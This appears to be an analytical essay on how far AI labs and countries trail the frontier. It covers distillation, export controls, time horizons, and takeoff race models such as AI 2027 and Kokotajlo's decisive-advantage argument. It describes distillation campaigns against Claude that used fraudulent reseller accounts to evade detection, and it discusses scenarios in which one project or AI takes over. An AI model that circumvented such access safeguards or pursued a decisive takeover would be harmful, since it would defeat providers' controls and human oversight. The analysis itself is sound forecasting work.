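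A minimum development time has the same effect on the averages. The exponential distribution allows a rival to succeed in its first week, which is unrealistic for a large model. If every rival needs at least six months and the average is still 12 months, the first and last again succeed after 7.2 and 19.7 months on average. The 2.4-month figure is therefore close to a lower limit for five equally capable rivals that all start when the leader succeeds.

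A developer that has caught up can also share its work with those still behind. DeepSeek described how it trained R1, so later developers could start from its method. Suppose the first of five independent followers publishes its method after 2.4 months, and the other four then need three months each on average instead of 12. The last catches up after 8.7 months instead of 27.4. If the first follower publishes its weights, the other four can run an equally capable model the same day.

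### Lags between labs in one country

Epoch AI's scores make it possible to compare real followers at a single level. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released on March 25, 2025, scored 144.0 on the index. Six other developers had released a model above that level by early December:

| Developer | Country | Model | Release | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | o3 | April 16 | 0.7 |
| xAI | US | Grok 4 | July 9 | 3.5 |
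| Alibaba | China | Qwen3 Thinking | July 25 | 4.0 |
| Anthropic | US | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29 | 6.2 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2 Thinking | November 6 | 7.4 |
| DeepSeek | China | V3.2 | December 1 | 8.2 |

The first follower took less than a month, the last took more than eight months, and the six averaged five. The average would be longer if it included developers that had not yet reached the level. OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, three months before Google's release, so its short lag does not reflect fast copying.

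China's four-month lag at this level was Alibaba's. Anthropic, an American lab, reached this level two months after Alibaba, though their order is uncertain because each score has a margin of error of two to three points. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.1, missed it by only 0.2 points in August, and counting that model would cut Anthropic's lag to 4.4 months. Even then, the gap between American labs would be about as large as the gap between the two countries. Within China, Moonshot was 3.4 months behind Alibaba, and DeepSeek was 4.2 months behind it.

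By Epoch AI's scores, the American lead also passed between firms, from Google to OpenAI in April 2025, to xAI in July, back to OpenAI in August and back to Google in November. No lab held it for more than three and a half months, although Chinese models have trailed the US by seven months on average. Some of these leads, such as xAI's 0.7 points over o3, are within the margin of error.

The ranking of labs can change within months, so a forecast about one lab should use that lab's latest results, while a forecast about the two countries can give more weight to a long-term average.

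### When a country counts as one developer

A country figure is the right one for a government that wants to know when any developer in a rival country will reach some level. That date depends only on the first firm to get there, whether or not it shares anything with the others. What the rival state could build for itself depends on whether it can pool its labs' models, chips and staff.

Models are the easiest to pool, particularly in China, where nearly all the leading developers publish their weights. A ministry in China, or in any other country with enough chips, can run the best of these models on the day it comes out. But although Moonshot could download Alibaba's model in July 2025, it didn't release its own model of about the same level until more than three months later.

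National totals of computing power are more misleading. Waters cites estimates of 53.7 gigawatts of data-center capacity in the US and 31.9 in China, together about 86 percent of the world's total. Much of this capacity runs ordinary business software or serves AI models to customers, and it belongs to many companies. A state that wanted to use it for one training run would have to take it from them and connect the data centers.

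Even then, more chips would shorten only the computing part of the delay. Suppose a lab needs eight months for research and testing and four for training. Five times as many chips would cut the training to 0.8 months at best, and the total from 12 months to 8.8. The saving would be larger if a shortage of chips were also slowing the lab's experiments.

Cottier estimates that GPT-3 and Meta's copy of it each took a core team of 25 people or fewer, so a government might need to move only a few dozen people to transfer important know-how. Making them work well together, or stopping them from resigning, would be harder than moving them.

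Pooling also has a drawback, because one national project replaces several separate attempts. In the example with five independent rivals, the first succeeds after 2.4 months on average, so a merged project would have to be more than five times as fast as a single lab to beat that. If six months of the delay is common to all the labs, the merged project only has to beat 7.2 months, which it can do at less than twice a single lab's speed. A merger therefore helps most when the labs are repeating each other's work or when none of them has enough chips alone.

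The Soviet and American bomb programs each worked under one government, so it makes sense to compare them as countries. Leading AI labs still compete with others in their own country. Unless a forecaster explains when and how a government would combine its country's labs, the forecast should use the lag of the country's best firm and treat combined labs as a separate scenario with its own probability.

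### Rules for converting

| From | To | Rule | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's lag | Another firm in that country | Add the firm's lag behind its national leader, at the same level of capability | Giving every Chinese lab the lag of the best one |
| Several firms' lags | Their country | Take the shortest | Predicting too late a date for the country |
| One rival's average time | The first or last rival | Use the number of rivals and the delay they share | Using an average for a question about the first arrival |
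| A national total of chips or staff | One developer | Count only what that developer can use | Crediting a lab with its whole country's resources |
| Countries or regions | People | Weight by population | Mistaking the average country for the average person |
| Firms | Workers | Weight by number of staff | Treating a small shop like a large employer |
| Number of users | Amount of use | Multiply by use per person | Mistaking wide use for heavy use |
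| Use | Ability to build | None exists | Expecting the Emirates to lead in models because they lead in use |

Adding the gap between two firms to the leading firm's lag gives the exact lag of the other firm only if both figures are for the same level of capability. At 144.0 on Epoch AI's index, Alibaba's lag was 4.0 months and Moonshot followed 3.4 months later, so Moonshot's lag was 7.4 months. Adding 3.4 months to the seven-month average for China would mix different levels and different years. A country's lag at a given level is that of its first firm to reach it, so China's lag at 144.0 is Alibaba's 4.0 months, not the three Chinese labs' average of 6.6.

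Weighting by population can change an average across countries. In Microsoft's figures for the second quarter of 2026, the Global North was at 28.8 percent and the South at 16.2 percent. The simple average of the two is 22.5 percent, but the world figure was 18.8 percent because about four-fifths of working-age people live in the South. The 41-year average lag is not weighted by population, so a country of one million people counts as much as India for any technology where both have an estimate.

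The share of firms that use AI and the share of workers employed at those firms can differ even more. Suppose one company with 910 employees uses AI and nine companies with ten employees each do not. Then 10 percent of the companies use AI, but 91 percent of the workers are at a company that does.

Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which reports surveys of Americans, found in August 2026 that 60.8 percent of adults under 65 used generative AI. That is nearly twice Microsoft's latest share for the US, which is based on computer activity rather than surveys. The tracker also found that 40.5 percent of employed people used generative AI for work, but that it was used in only 5.3 percent of all working hours. A model of economic output that took 60.8 percent as its measure of AI use would overstate the share of working hours spent using AI more than elevenfold.

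## Projecting the replication lag forward

The six-month estimate will still hold next year only if followers improve as fast as the leader. Suppose the leader gains r_A points a year on a capability index and the follower gains r_B. Over a year, the backward-looking gap then changes by

12 × (1 − r_B / r_A) months

If a follower gains three-quarters as many points in a year as the leader, it falls three months further behind, so a six-month lag grows to nine months. If it gains half as many, the lag grows to 12 months. Copying, chips and cheaper training methods all affect the lag by changing either the leader's or the follower's rate of progress.

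### Distillation

Distillation originally meant training a small model to match the probabilities that a large one gives to every possible next word. Closed models don't reveal those probabilities, so a rival instead sends the stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to reproduce them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a small public example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The practice is legal and common, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' outputs to train competitors.

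OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting o1's hidden reasoning to build R1. Anthropic has since published counts of the exchanges with Claude that it attributes to Chinese labs, beginning with Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026):

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Anthropic's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | February 2026 |
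| MiniMax | Over 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | June 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | September 2026 |

The June figure comes from *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, and the September figure comes from *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic traced the February traffic through internet addresses and account data. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

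The US government makes stronger claims than the companies do. CyberScoop reports that in September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese firms of campaigns that "form the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy. A US official told Reuters that the government considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed.

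China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). In private talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

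Independent analysts mostly side with those two people. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens by February, which is plenty, since Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens of this kind of data. But copied answers only give a model a good start. To get much better at reasoning, the model has to attempt tasks itself and learn from the results, which requires the lab's own chips. Lambert therefore expects distillation to matter less as this stage of training grows.

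The dates also limit what Moonshot could have copied. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 37 days before Kimi K3, and Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, concludes that it probably came too late to contribute to K3's training. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees that distillation helps but denies that it is the main cause of Chinese progress. SCSP, which wants stronger defenses against copying, accepts that benchmark scores cannot separate the effect of distillation from that of a lab's own engineering.

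### What copying is worth in months

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether labs with a tenth of the leader's computing power can keep up. It estimates that distillation might let them reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. The evidence is thin and varies by subject. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with 7 billion parameters, the smaller model scored 92.8 percent on a mathematics benchmark, compared with R1's 97.3 percent, but only 49.1 percent on graduate-level science questions, compared with R1's 71.5 percent.

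To turn a saving in computing power into time, a forecaster needs to know how fast the power required for a fixed level of capability falls. If it falls by a factor g each year, a one-time saving by a factor S is worth

ln S / ln g years

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that g is between 16 and 60 for models released from 2023 to 2025. An older estimate, for pretraining from 2012 to 2023, is about 3.

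| | g = 60 | g = 16 | g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation cuts the power needed to a third | 3 months | 5 months | 12 months |
| The follower has a tenth of the leader's power | 7 months | 10 months | 25 months |

The older rate would imply lags of more than a year even with distillation, longer than most measured lags. With MIRI's rates, a lab with a tenth of the leader's power would be 7 to 10 months behind without distillation and about 3.5 to 5 months behind with it. Distillation could then explain a large share of the catch-up, three to five months, but not all of it.

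This estimate is rough because "a third" is only one reading of "several times", MIRI's rates probably already include some gains from distillation, and Lambert doubts that anyone can easily express the benefit as a time gap. A lab also wouldn't lose the whole benefit if it lost access to one teacher model. Lambert notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and Constantin reports that Moonshot turned to Google's and Meta's models when OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy.

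The share of progress that comes from copying matters even more if the leader slows down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate China's homegrown capabilities from those it derives from the US, including through distillation and smuggled chips. Suppose both countries gain 14 points a year, and the US is seven points ahead when it halves its pace. China catches up in one year if all of its progress is homegrown, but needs two if half of that progress depends on copying and slows along with the US.

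### Chips and export controls

A shortage of chips slows a follower by leaving it less computing power for training and for the experiments that show what to train. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The gap is smaller for the best-equipped Chinese labs. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American computing advantage at about nine to one between the countries but about 3.5 to one between a leading American lab and its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that the 3.5-fold advantage makes research perhaps 1.9 times as fast, other things being equal, because research is hard to divide into parallel tasks.

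At that ratio, the follower would fall almost six months further behind every year. It hasn't, because it doesn't have to discover everything itself. Chinese labs have also rented American chips in other countries, which export controls did not prevent until recently. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), a German news article, cites a report that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3.

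A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 targets these rentals. It requires a license to supply American chips to a data center abroad that provides Chinese firms with more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is very little for a frontier lab. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations. At 40 percent of their top speed, 750 H100s would take about five months to train R1, and over four years to train a model that needed ten times as many operations.

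The first reports of delays appeared a week later. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), another Reuters story, cites unnamed people familiar with the labs. They said Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, and that the chip rule could delay the model to early 2027 or later. They also said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its computing power abroad, which would put Kimi K4 in mid-2027. The delays attributed to the chip rule are still forecasts, made by people with an interest in how others see the rule's effect.

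These delays make Ahmed's warning of a lag of up to nine months plausible. If a lab releases models every 12 months instead of every six, its average lag grows by three months, for example from six to nine, even if each new model is as close to the frontier at release as the last one was. But if each release brings only the usual improvement, the lab progresses at half its former pace and falls another six months behind every year.

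But not every Chinese lab shares Moonshot's difficulties. Z.ai has partly switched on a data center that uses Chinese chips. Moonshot itself is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. A nine-month lag would also be within the historical range, since Epoch AI has measured Chinese lags of up to 14 months.

Epoch AI thinks the gap between the United States and China is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because American firms are building very large data centers and China cannot quickly make enough advanced chips. Epoch AI is less certain about later years, when Chinese chip production may have caught up. Export controls also take time to affect the lag, because a lab can still release models it trained before losing access to chips.

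### Cheaper training methods

A shortage of chips gives followers a reason to use them more efficiently. A language model compares each piece of a text with all the others, so the computation needed rises steeply with the text's length. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese labs had found ways to cut the complexity of these calculations about tenfold. In late November, while GLM-5.5 was late, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion.

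A better method closes the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. Epoch AI applies this test to inventing methods and copying them. Followers have talented researchers and a strong incentive to save computing power. But the leaders can test more ideas and pay higher salaries, and OpenAI and Google introduced most of the major advances. Of the ways to save computing power that Epoch AI examines, only invention would let a follower overtake the leader.

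Copying methods is often quick. Within seven months, a small academic team with little public information came fairly close to the performance of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Epoch AI also reports a rumor that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method about two weeks after the announcement of o1. But leaders copy too, and Chinese labs make that easy by publishing their methods and weights. A follower that learns a new method on the day of release still has to train a model with it. If training takes three months, as in Epoch AI's example, the lag cannot be much shorter unless the follower had already started.

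I expect efficiency gains to keep followers from falling far behind, but not to let them catch up while they have less computing power than the leaders.

### Unreleased models

A public comparison starts the clock when the leader releases a model, but the leader may have been using it for some time. If the follower holds its models back too, the correction is

actual lag = public lag + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

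Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview dates the first internal use of an early version to February 24, 2026. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, so the holding time was 42 days, or 1.4 months. If a Chinese model matches Mythos Preview on December 23, as scaling01 projected from Moonshot's trend, it will be 8.6 months behind the announcement and 9.9 months behind the first internal use. If the Chinese lab uses its model internally for a month before releasing it, the lag between the two labs' first internal uses will be 8.9 months.

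The correction is smaller for a weaker follower, such as Kimi K3. A released model, GPT-5.4 Pro, had passed K3's score by March 5, only nine days after Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview. If that early version was already better than K3, the lower end of K3's gap rises only from 4.4 to 4.7 months. The upper end also becomes uncertain, since some lab may have been using an equally good model before February.

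A forecaster who counts only generally available models should use a longer holding time than one who counts announced models, because a lab can announce a model without releasing it to the public. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from the public, and that OpenAI planned to release a similar model only to a small group of companies. Anthropic's first model of this class for general use was Fable 5, released in June, three and a half months after Mythos Preview's first internal use.

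Followers also delay releasing their models, as DeepMind did for a year with Gopher. Little is known about how long Chinese labs use their models internally before release. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba keeps the weights of its best models closed, but this isn't a release delay because customers can still use those models. With so little evidence, adding one to two months for unreleased models is reasonable, but the six-week figure comes from one model, so it is not an average.

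### How adoption and replication affect each other

Wide use can help a leader stay ahead or a follower catch up, because customers' payments buy chips for the next model. Larridin, a company that measures AI use in businesses, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models do reasonably well on about 75 percent of the engineering tasks it tracks, at a fifth of the cost of American ones. But Lambert observes that Chinese labs have more money than they can spend on computing, because chips are scarce. More customers may even slow their research, since serving customers also takes chips.

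Wide use of a model also gives other labs more opportunities to copy it. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so labs there went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests, which made it harder to detect. A leading lab can restrict access, but that slows adoption by legitimate users. Fable 5 doesn't answer questions about security, biology, chemistry or distillation, according to the newsletter article *Behold Mythos!*, so some honest researchers have to wait for a version that does. Lambert expects every leading lab to keep selling access to developers, even though it makes copying possible.

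A follower that replicates the leader's model and publishes the weights can in turn shorten the adoption lag of a country without access, because even people the leader refused to sell to can then run an equal model. It can also shorten the next lab's replication lag, because other developers can train on the model's outputs. Lambert suggests that open models may be easier to learn from than closed ones.

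A forecaster can include links between the two delays but still needs to estimate each one separately. Suppose the leader won't sell to a country's hospitals, a rival matches its model after six months and publishes the weights the same day, and the hospitals need two more years to bring the model into routine use. The hospitals wait 30 months in total. If the replication lag rises to nine months, they wait 33 months. If the leader sells to them from the start, they wait 24 months, however long the rival takes. If the hospitals finish a year early, the rival's release date doesn't change.

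### Stating a range

A forecast of the lag should give a range with a probability, because the lag has varied a lot in three years. The example below forecasts the best Chinese model's backward-looking gap in general capability in December 2027, counting only released models. It starts from a six-month gap, applies the formula for relative pace, and assigns probabilities by judgment.

| Chinese pace relative to the American pace | How it could happen | Lag in December 2027 | Probability |
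|---|---|---|---|
| 15% faster | American labs slow down, or a Chinese lab finds a much better method | 4 months | 15% |
| Equal | Labs find other chips and other models to copy | 6 months | 35% |
| Three-quarters | Controls on chips and distillation partly work | 9 months | 35% |
| Half | Rented chips disappear and Chinese ones fall short | 12 months | 15% |

The average is just under eight months, and a reasonable 80 percent range is 4 to 12 months. Counting unreleased models would move the whole range up by one to two months, unless Chinese labs hold theirs back for as long. A forecast for Moonshot alone should be higher, because Moonshot depends heavily on rented chips and the best Chinese model may come from another lab.

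The range should be wider for later dates. If the follower moves at three-quarters of the leader's pace, the lag reaches 12 months after two years, and at half the pace it reaches 18. Those rates are unlikely to stay fixed for long, because a follower that falls further behind has more published work to learn from, and China may be making many more of its own chips by then.

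## Putting the delay into a model of an AI race

A model of an AI race needs two durations, the replication lag, L, and the length of takeoff, T. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at AI research to far beyond it. It might be short because an AI that can do research helps build a better one, which does research faster still. If L is longer than T, the leader finishes takeoff before the follower begins it.

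Suppose the lag is seven months, the average that Epoch AI found for China, and both developers need the same time for takeoff.

| | T = 3 months | T = 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Leader begins | Month 0 | Month 0 |
| Leader finishes | Month 3 | Month 12 |
| Follower begins | Month 7 | Month 7 |
| Follower finishes | Month 10 | Month 19 |
| Both in takeoff at once | Never | 5 months |

The leader finishes takeoff seven months ahead in both columns. If takeoff takes three months, the follower is then still four months from human-level ability at AI research. If it takes 12 months, the follower is already five months into its own takeoff and may have AI good enough to defend itself with.

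Replacing the seven months with 41 years, the average adoption lag, raises L to 492 months, and the leader finishes alone for any T shorter than that. Most takeoff forecasts put T between a few months and a few years, so the result is the same whichever of them is right. If L is instead the few days ChatGPT took to reach most countries, even a one-month takeoff is long enough for every rival to join in. Both numbers are adoption delays, and neither measures how soon a rival can build the model.

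Here, L is the forward-looking gap at the level where takeoff begins, counted from the leader's first internal use. If takeoff lasts six months, a forecaster who uses Kimi K3's backward-looking gap of about five months would expect an overlap, but one who uses scaling01's forward-looking projection of 8.6 months for Moonshot would not.

The answer can also differ between rivals. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a fictional scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts the leading company about a month ahead of its American competitors and more than six months ahead of the best Chinese one. If takeoff lasted three months, the leader would finish before the Chinese company began, but its American competitors would by then be about two months into theirs.

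Neither duration is certain, so a forecaster needs the probability that L exceeds T. The earlier forecast of China's lag in December 2027 gave a 15 percent probability to 4 months, 35 percent to 6 months, 35 percent to 9 months and 15 percent to 12 months. The table uses this forecast as a stand-in for L, uses invented probabilities for T, and assumes that L and T are independent.

| T | Probability of this T | Chance that L is longer | Contribution |
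|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| 8 months | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| 18 months | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 48 months | 30% | 0% | 0% |

The leader has a 30 percent chance of finishing alone. Using only the average lag, just under eight months, would give 20 percent, because it would leave out the cases in which takeoff takes eight months and the lag is nine or 12 months.

### From months to capability

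A lag in months can also be converted into a difference in capability if capability is measured on a scale that grows at a known rate. The usual choice is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours.

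If the follower moves along the same curve as the leader, L months later, and the horizon doubles every d months, then

leader's horizon / follower's horizon = 2^(L/d)

With L = 7 and d = 3.6, the ratio is about 3.85, so a follower seven months behind a model with a 27-hour horizon would have a seven-hour horizon.

The same lag used to correspond to a smaller gap. METR (2026) estimates that the doubling time from 2019 to 2025 was about seven months. At that pace, a seven-month lag meant a twofold gap.

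| Lag | Ratio if d = 7 months | Ratio if d = 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| 3 months | 1.35 | 1.78 |
| 7 months | 2.00 | 3.85 |
| 12 months | 3.28 | 10.08 |

The formula gives absurd results when the delay is an adoption lag. Comin and Hobijn's published average of 45 years is 540 months, or 150 doublings, so the leader's model could do tasks about 10⁴⁵ times as long as the follower's could. If the follower's model could do tasks that take a person one second, the leader's could do tasks that take a person 10⁴⁵ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe, which is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds.

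The ratio is less sensitive to measurement error than the horizons are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the error cancels when one horizon is divided by another. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A 10 percent change in the 3.6-month doubling time would put the ratio for a seven-month lag between 3.4 and 4.5. One untested possibility is that METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which could make the doubling time itself wrong.

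Equal ratios between time horizons don't always represent equal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time a human needs to do it. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of human time. The formula is therefore more reliable for today's leading models, whose horizons are hours long, than for those of a few years ago.

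A more serious doubt is whether the trend holds for ordinary work. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant factor of 33 would also cancel in the ratio. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolation implied. That would mean a longer d for ordinary work and a smaller advantage for the leader. At a doubling time of seven months, the leader's advantage would again be a factor of two.

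The lag that gives a ratio of 3.85 is a difference of about eight points on Epoch AI's index. The ratio doesn't mean that the leader's AI is 3.85 times as useful, or that its owner is 3.85 times as powerful.

### When the leader speeds up first

The formula holds d constant, but takeoff would shorten it. Suppose the leader's pace rises fivefold when its AI reaches some threshold, and the follower reaches that threshold seven months later and speeds up by the same factor. The table shows progress in months of work at the old pace, counted from the threshold.

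| Month | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −7 | 7 |
| 3 | 15 | −4 | 19 |
| 7 | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| 14 | 70 | 35 | 35 |

The gap grows from 7 to 35 months of progress at the old pace. The lag in time is still seven months, since the leader reaches the 35-month mark in month 7 and the follower reaches it in month 14. If every 3.6 months of progress at the old pace still doubles the time horizon, the leader's time horizon goes from 3.85 times the follower's to about 840 times.

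The earlier formula for relative pace gives the wrong answer here. With the follower at a fifth of the leader's pace for seven months, the formula would add 5.6 months to the lag. It assumes the leader was already moving at its present pace when it passed the follower's present levels, but here the leader passed them before it sped up.

The example also assumes that the follower gets no benefit from the leader's threshold until it reaches the threshold itself. In practice it might rent the leader's new model for its own research, or read about the methods that the new model helped to find. The follower's pace would then rise early, and the lag would shrink:

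| Follower's pace before the threshold | Lag in time at the threshold | Gap in months of old-pace progress |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7 months | 35 |
| Doubled | 3.5 months | 17.5 |
| Fivefold, like the leader's | 1.4 months | 7 |

So the outcome depends on whether the speed-up stays inside the leading lab. The delay that matters here is the time until one rival lab can use research tools as good as the leader's, not the time until the average country begins to use AI.

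Some evidence suggests that a leader has already sped up. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and it tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. At twice the pace, a seven-month lag equals 14 months of progress at the old rate.

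That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, so the 14 months could be from 8 to 20. The estimate falls to 1.4 times, or about ten months, when the analysis includes other labs' models. Outsiders can't easily check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The speedup looks real to me, but its size is poorly known, so a race model should use a range.

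### How published models set the lag

The original comparison of L and T is in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He argues that if takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before any other has begun. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. If it lasts months or years, either outcome is possible, depending on the lead. His evidence on leads is the list of past races between the superpowers, and he leaves the wider economy's use of AI out of the comparison.

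In Bostrom's argument, the winner of the race could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead in technology and other resources to take over the world. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued, against people who expected gradual progress, that such an advantage was still possible. Kokotajlo accepted AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but move 10 to 100 times faster, and still saw at least a 30 percent chance that a single project could take over.

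Kokotajlo starts his argument by claiming that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. For instance, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If technology moves 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years should give the same advantage as a 30-year lead did then. A lab could build such a lead without out-inventing the rest of the world combined, by keeping its own discoveries secret while using everyone else's public ones.

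Kokotajlo assumes that the leader is one year ahead, which he considers normal for technology projects, and that spying, sales and leaks narrow the lead to six months. These values are his judgment, supported by analogies such as the Soviet atomic bomb. He includes adoption only as a way for ideas to reach competitors, because a product on sale is easier to copy.

Kokotajlo equates the six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution, but the speeds he assumes give 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead meets his 30-year standard only if progress is at least 60 times as fast as it was then, and a seven-month lead only if it is at least about 51 times as fast.

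Kokotajlo later found a bigger problem, which was that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) therefore withdraws the claim that the leader's advantage would tend to lengthen. He compares two projects that keep all their discoveries secret to identical cars accelerating onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart, as in the first row of the table above. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance then grows only slightly, and the lead in seconds shrinks sharply.

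The correction doesn't rule out a decisive lead. Kokotajlo still thought one company doing 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give it such a lead. A commenter asked whether power might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time, and Kokotajlo agreed that this could make a better model. If so, the 35 months of progress in the example matter more than the unchanged seven months.

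*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland et al., 2025) is a detailed scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain. It places OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind and DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, about six months behind in mid-2026. It presents the wider range as imagined and attributes China's lag to a shortage of chips. Six months was a good guess, since CAISI measured the same lag for GLM-5.2 that summer.

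In AI 2027, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing humans at everything during 2027. AI 2027 treats a pace up to about five times slower or faster as plausible, which puts T between about two and a half months and five years. With a six-month lag, DeepCent would entirely miss a takeoff of two and a half months, but would take part in four and a half years of a five-year one.

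AI 2027 also describes an acceleration like the one worked out above, but smaller. By March 2027 in the story, AI makes OpenBrain's progress on algorithms four times as fast. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to computing power, so if computing power keeps growing as before, overall progress becomes 2.5 times as fast. A six-month lag would then equal 15 months of progress at the old pace. For overall progress to be five times as fast, algorithms would have to improve nine times as fast.

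In *AI 2027*, China steals the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2 in February 2027. The theft brings China's lag at the Agent-2 level close to zero, but OpenBrain has Agent-3 a month later. The scenario treats adoption separately. Junior programmers struggle to find jobs in late 2026, and the US Department of Defense buys AI but is slow to integrate it. Neither development determines how far DeepCent is behind OpenBrain.

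The group's later work concentrates on the leader. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will automate coding and how quickly superintelligence will follow. It put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The group's 2026 update moved the dates slightly earlier, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets METR's findings at Anthropic as several months ahead of the original *AI 2027* timeline. The coding milestone is an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. The model therefore gives T for the leader, and a forecaster studying a race has to add L.

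Tom Davidson's takeoff model also needs an L from elsewhere. According to Scott Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Davidson predicts about three years between AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with clearly superhuman AI within another year. If takeoff includes the whole period, T is up to four years, and at four years a rival seven months behind begins when the leader is about 15 percent of the way through. If takeoff begins when AI can do every job, T is at most a year, and the two takeoffs overlap for at most five months. Forecasters must therefore measure the lag at the starting point they chose for T. Davidson's milestones describe what AI can do, and the share of jobs in which employers use it would trail behind.

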